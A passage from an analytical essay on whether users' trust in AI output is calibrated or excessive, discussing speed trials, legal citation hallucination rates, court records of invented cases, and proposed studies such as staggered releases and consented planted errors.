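People find this kind of loss hard to notice because they do each task only once, so they know how long it took with AI but have to guess how long it would have taken without it. They may also remember watching the code appear better than they remember fixing it. In the JetBrains survey, 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster, while 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI output and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. These answers can all be true, but they don't show whether the developers finished sooner. Neither does the finding that 86% of Anthropic's respondents reported gains in speed.

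The trial tested tools from early 2025 on a small group of experts who knew their projects well, a setting where AI had the least to add. METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

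METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. That left the trial with the people and the work that AI helped least. The developers who refused were confident enough in the benefit of AI to turn down paid work that they would have had to do without it. Some of them must have been right about the benefit, but METR couldn't measure how many.

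The later estimate doesn't show that the developers in the first trial had judged well. Someone who believed throughout 2025 in a 20% saving would have been badly wrong at the start of the year and perhaps about right by the end, without having learned anything. Fixed trust like this can look well calibrated whenever the technology happens to match it.

Skilled developers could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower, even after finishing the tasks. This is a problem for the calibrated reading, which assumes that people notice how well delegation works and adjust. Developers may judge the AI's error rate better than their speed, because they can count the faults that turn up in tests but never get to compare their time with how long the same task would have taken without AI. Users who skip the tests have no such count, and have to rely on the same kind of general impression that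 misled the developers about their speed.

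## Data that could tell the readings apart

Suppose people give an AI model 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard, and then give the same tasks to a newer model. The error rate falls from 10% to 2% on the easy tasks and from 30% to 25% on the hard ones. People check 60% of the old model's outputs and 45% of the new model's, and checking an output always catches any error in it.

People could have gone from checking 60% of the time to 45% by dropping most of their checks on easy tasks and still checking the hard ones, or by checking both kinds 15 points less often.

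| | Before | Selective cut | Cut across the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks checked | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Hard tasks checked | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| All tasks checked | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Uncaught errors on easy tasks | 30 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Uncaught errors on hard tasks | 30 | 25 | 43.75 |
| All uncaught errors | 60 | 34 | 51.25 |

The overall checking rate is the same in both cases. Uncaught errors fall in both too, so a drop in errors doesn't show that people cut back on checking in the right places. If a check takes 3 minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour, the total time lost also falls from 90 hours, to 56.5 in one case and about 74 in the other, because the model's improvement outweighs the worse checking. The two cases differ clearly only on the hard tasks, where people who cut back everywhere let through almost 50% more errors than before, even though the model has improved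 at those tasks.

### Error rates and checking rates for the same task

Real tasks also differ in how often the AI gets them wrong. To repeat the calculation with real data, a researcher needs, for each kind of task, a checking rate and an error rate that doesn't depend on users' complaints.

Outsiders can measure the error rates without seeing anyone's conversations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or the reference belonged to a different case. About 25% of citations were false with early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

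People with calibrated trust would have looked up fewer citations as GPT-3.5 gave way to GPT-4o, and more after GPT-5.1 arrived, once they had time to notice the change. If lookups stayed low throughout, that would favour overreliance. OpenAI holds the conversations, but lawyers look up cases in legal databases, so neither OpenAI nor the database companies can see both sets of data.

Several things could distort it. The rates are per citation, but users file whole documents. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing a false one at GPT-4o's rate and about 49% at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. Liu and colleagues modelled their requests on filings that courts had flagged, so ordinary requests may produce errors less often. The product also matters. UNC Law Library's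 *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that retrieve sources before answering, but those can be compared with the ChatGPT figures only if both count the same things as errors.

Checking thousands of outputs by hand is slow, so researchers may want to use an AI checker. In a test with planted errors, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of them. But it scored only 55.0% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct. If both figures cover the same items, roughly six in ten warnings were false alarms. Where errors are rare, such a checker would report far too many errors.

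The task categories also have to be narrow. Suppose that 250 of the 500 hard tasks have an error rate of 45% and the other 250 have a rate of 5%, and that people check 400 of the 500. If they check every risky task and spend the rest of their checks on the safe ones, 5 errors get through on average. If they choose at random, 25 do. If they check every safe task first, 45 do. A researcher who saw only "hard tasks, 80% checked" could not tell these cases apart, just as the overall rate did not show the difference between easy and hard tasks.

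### Following the same people

A developer could follow individual users to see what comes before a drop in checking. Someone who has checked 30 outputs and found nothing wrong has a reason to check less, but someone who has used 30 outputs unread has learned little except that no obvious disaster followed. If people cut back mainly after a run of clean checks, and check that kind of task more often again after finding a fault, their trust is following the evidence. If they check less after weeks of using outputs unread, they are forming a habit.

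The second half of that test could mislead, because a person who has just found a fault is often in the middle of a difficult project and would check more that week anyway. Looking at faults found by chance, such as one a colleague happened to spot, would help.

The records exist, but researchers have mostly sampled them in ways that don't show how individuals change over time. Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. That is enough for monthly averages but far too few to track any one person. The survey that Anthropic linked to usage does group sessions by person, but it covers only a few weeks.

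Anthropic (2026) also plans to extend its count of visible checks by comparing new users with experienced ones. That would still compare different people, as the figures for older and newer accounts do. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. A company could use the same design to track its employees' checks.

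A panel takes a year or more to produce results, and people change jobs, take on harder work and move between products in the meantime. Someone who stops checking answers in Claude may have started checking them in ChatGPT.

### New models, worse models and outages

The release of a new model changes the error rate on a known date, so it is a quicker way to test whether people also check output less on tasks where it is no better than the old one.

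Anthropic now samples usage in enough detail to track it hourly, so it could compare the days before and after a release. But it publishes the main breakdowns only by month, which is too coarse when a release may fall mid-month.

Daily data can mislead because usage varies with the calendar. Personal use makes up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so comparing the Thursday before a model release with the Saturday after it would mostly measure the effect of the weekend. Around the American tax deadline, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Developers also tend to release new features along with new models, and people may save up harder work for the new version.

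A developer could avoid most of these problems by giving the new model to a random half of its users a few weeks before the rest. Both groups would experience the same weekends, deadlines and news. The developer could also tell only some of the early users that they had a new model. If those users started checking its work less and the other early users did not, the drop would be a reaction to the model's reputation rather than its work.

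Falling quality is an even better test, but researchers have to work out how quickly a sensible user would notice it. Suppose the error rate rises from 2% to 10%. A user who checks one output in ten will catch an error after about 100 outputs on average, or two working weeks at ten outputs a day. A user who checks one in a hundred will need about 1,000 outputs, or 100 working days. So a month's delay before users resume checking doesn't show carelessness unless it has been compared with figures like these. Some users will also stop using the product instead of checking more, and in the records they will look like people who never reacted.

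Outages provide better evidence about dependence than about checking. When Claude is unavailable, people can wait, do the work by hand or turn to another product. An employer with data from both products could find out whether staff who switch to a weaker model check its work more closely, as they should. People who do the task well by hand have probably kept the knowledge that their checks depend on. But outages are short, and people mostly do urgent work during them.

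### Traces of checking outside the chat

The Fluency Index left out 13 behaviours that take place outside the chat. Anthropic considers these some of the most consequential and plans to study them with qualitative methods. Some of them leave records elsewhere. A coding tool logs test runs, a word processor stores the edits someone makes between pasting a text and sending it, and a chat service can count clicks on the links in an answer. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that compare AI-written legal work with court records, and use of such tools is itself a record of checking.

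As with any other check, people with calibrated trust would run more tests and open more sources where errors are common and costly.

Records of what people do are more reliable than their own accounts of their habits. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a survey of researchers in which 87% said they always verified AI-generated citations, while 42% said they copied reference entries in BibTeX, a common file format, without checking them. At least 29% must have given both answers. These answers may not conflict, since BibTeX entries also come from publishers' websites and search engines. The survey can't show whether these researchers checked their AI-generated citations, but a log of the sources they opened would.

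The traces can mislead too. Someone can open a source without reading it, or rewrite a paragraph for tone and leave a wrong figure in it. A specialist may spot an error at a glance and leave no trace. Coding agents now run many tests on their own, so researchers who count test runs have to separate out those the user started or at least looked at.

The time between an answer and the user's next action would be easy to add to the data. A user who accepts 2,400 words, the average output per prompt in Claude Code, after 20 seconds has not read them. A long gap, however, doesn't show that the user read the answer. According to Business Today, agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of session time waiting for a person, who may be reading closely or doing something else.

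### Planting errors with consent

An employer could run a more realistic version of the experiments with known errors. Staff would agree to receive some AI output with a deliberate error in it, making up a small share of the total, for some months. Before any work left the organization, the software would reveal the errors they had accepted.

Such a study would measure how often people catch errors in ordinary work, which the logs can't show. People with calibrated trust should catch most of the planted errors in work where mistakes are common or serious, and may miss many in trivial work. If people miss about as many errors in contracts as in meeting notes, that is strong evidence of overreliance, provided the errors are equally easy to spot in both.

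A study that measures how often users catch errors planted in AI outputs need not be large. To tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 65% with reasonable confidence, researchers need roughly 135 planted errors for each kind of task. At one error per hundred outputs, that means 13,500 outputs of each kind. If 100 people each used ten a day, they would get through these in just under three working weeks. In practice, researchers would need somewhat more errors, because some people would receive more than one.

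Some of the test material for legal work already exists. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs and planted errors in half of them, ranging from nonexistent cases to slightly wrong page numbers. They built the set to test AI checkers, but it would work equally well for testing people. Their AI checker also found several real mistakes in briefs from before the chatbot era, so anyone using the set would have to verify the supposedly clean excerpts.

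The main weakness is that people who know errors are coming will look harder for them. That inflates every catch rate, but it distorts comparisons between contracts and meeting notes less. The planted errors also change the risk being studied. On a task where the model is wrong 2% of the time, one extra error per hundred outputs raises the rate by half, so a sensible participant would check more. Researchers can limit both effects by planting fewer errors over a longer period, though the study would then take longer.

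### What invented court citations show

Courts already keep a public record of uncaught errors. When a lawyer or a member of the public files a document that cites a case an AI made up, the judge often mentions this in a written decision. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin collects such decisions worldwide. His total was 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

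Each of these filings is nearly ideal evidence that one person relied on AI too much, because the filer missed an error that was easy to find. Suppose that looking up a citation takes 2 minutes and that filing a false one takes up ten hours of a lawyer's time. By the checking rule, the lookup saves time on average if more than one citation in 300 is false. GPT-5.1's rate was about 20 times that. Even if courts noticed only one false citation in ten, the threshold would be 3.3%, still about half of GPT-5.1's rate. This estimate leaves out the harm to clients and opponents.

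Court decisions sometimes record why nobody checked the AI's output, which usage logs never do. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which attorneys blamed a lack of time, and courts have noted that people without a lawyer often don't know that AI can invent a case. The attorneys are like employees with too much output to read, while the people without a lawyer misjudge the risk. However, a lawyer facing a penalty has an obvious reason to give the explanation that seems most excusable.

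Of the 1,492 American cases in the database on 12 October, Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. Willison (2025) admits in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he naively expected publicity about the first well-known case to keep other lawyers from repeating the mistake.

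None of this shows whether people in general became less careful. Writers have used the same database to report opposite trends. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an acceleration, with 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 against 526 in all of 2025. Robert reports a worldwide decline, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Both can be right, since the count could have risen through 2025 and then fallen.

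Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between Vaquill AI's count and Robert's, but only 117 cases in total date from the quarter that began on 1 October, so at least 33 of the added cases are older.

The larger problem is the missing denominator. The number of recorded cases is a product of four things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share of drafts with a false citation × share of those that the filer misses × share of those that a court notices and Charlotin finds

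Only the third factor concerns checking. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, which would mean that the second factor fell. Suppose that between the first and third quarters AI-assisted filings grew by 30%, the share of drafts with a false citation halved, and courts noticed the same share of false citations as before. Recorded cases fell by 19%, so under these assumptions the share of false citations that filers missed must have risen by about 25%. The count can therefore fall while checking gets worse, as in the example of the 1,000 tasks.

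Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study that found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from near zero in 2022. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The number of AI-assisted filings, and therefore the error rate per filing, is uncertain by a factor of ten.

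The Stanford researchers calibrated their method on filings from Charlotin's database because they could be confident that those filings involved AI. But the people behind those filings had not checked them well, so the method may recognise careless AI use more readily than AI text that a lawyer has thoroughly revised. If so, it leaves careful users out of the denominator and makes AI users look more careless than they are.

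A better approach is to draw a random sample of filings and look up every citation, so that the error count doesn't depend on what judges notice. Court records make this possible. *The New Pro Se* (2026) matched 97.0% of 12,842 complaints to federal court data. Among complaints that didn't use a standard form, those flagged as AI-written after ChatGPT's release had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 in unflagged ones. Because AI-assisted filings contain more citations that could be false, a fair comparison has to count errors per citation as well as per filing.

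Researchers have already audited scientific papers in this way. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study by Topaz and colleagues of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

It is still not a rate per AI-assisted paper. If ten times as many authors were drafting with AI, each could have been as careful as before. Across subfields of the preprint site arXiv, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found a correlation of 0.441 between estimated AI use and the rate of invented references, so differences in use account for only about a fifth of the variation. Papers by single authors and small teams had considerably higher rates. Co-authors may catch each other's errors, or people who work alone may rely on AI more.

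Some bad references don't come from the author's own use of AI. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same erroneous title in 16 papers, which suggests that researchers copy references from one another. Topaz and colleagues also name paper mills and deliberate manipulation as possible causes.

### Privacy and access

Connecting a conversation with its outcome requires knowing that both belong to the same person. Invented legal citations show that this can be both easy and intrusive. A made-up case name is nearly unique, and courts publish it, so a developer could search its stored conversations for the name and see whether the user had asked if the case was real. Doing so would link a named litigant to a private, possibly legally privileged conversation about a lawsuit.

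Anthropic linked its survey to usage through a system designed to protect privacy, so some links are possible without exposing anyone's chats. The same approach could join conversations to later test results or corrections, but the groups left to compare would be small. The linked sample has about 9,700 people with at most 20 sessions each, or no more than 194,000 sessions. Spread evenly over 200 kinds of task, that is at most 970 per task. If 5% of those contain an error, there are about 49 such sessions per task, and splitting them by stakes and by date leaves around 12 in each group. Groups that small are too noisy to interpret and may be unsafe to publish.

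Asking people for permission avoids the legal problem but could bias the sample toward careful people, who may be more willing to be observed. Employers can see both the AI sessions and what became of the work, but their staff may check the AI's output more because they are being watched.

The companies with the best records also profit when people delegate more, which is a reason for outsiders to choose the questions and task categories before anyone sees the answers. The profit motive is no reason to assume bad faith, and Anthropic has published several findings that reflect poorly on its users or its product. An outside team could test most of the predictions without the transcripts, using a table of checking rates by task and week with very small groups removed.

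### Which data to collect first

The ranking below weighs how much each measurement would settle against what it would cost. The costs are rough judgments.

| Rank | Measurement | What it could settle | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One classifier applied to all stored samples, with checking by task set beside independent error rates | Whether the rise in directive use was real, and whether visible checking fell mainly where models improved | Low for a developer that kept the conversations |
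| 2 | A staggered release, with test runs and opened sources logged | Whether trust spreads to tasks that did not improve | Moderate; the developer has to delay the release for some users |
| 3 | Planted errors with consent | How many errors people catch, and whether they catch the costly ones | Moderate; needs a willing employer |
| 4 | Random audits of filings or papers | How many errors get through in one field | Moderate to high; someone has to verify each citation |
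| 5 | The same users over a year or more | Whether people cut back after clean checks or out of habit | High, and slow |
| 6 | Behaviour during outages | Whether people can still do the work themselves | Low, but says little about checking |

The first measurement ranks highest because the others can mostly describe only what people do from now on. Directive use rose and fell in 2025, and a planted-error study that starts next year can't show how carefully people were reading then. Audits can cover past work, since old filings and papers remain available, but only work that somebody published or filed. The first measurement is not the most precise, because most checking happens outside the chat.

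For now, a staggered release and a planted-error study would work well together. The release would show where people stop checking, and the planted errors would show how many mistakes they miss as a result. Programming is the easiest place to start because the tools already log tests. Legal work would be more informative because its errors are harder to notice and often harm someone other than the user.
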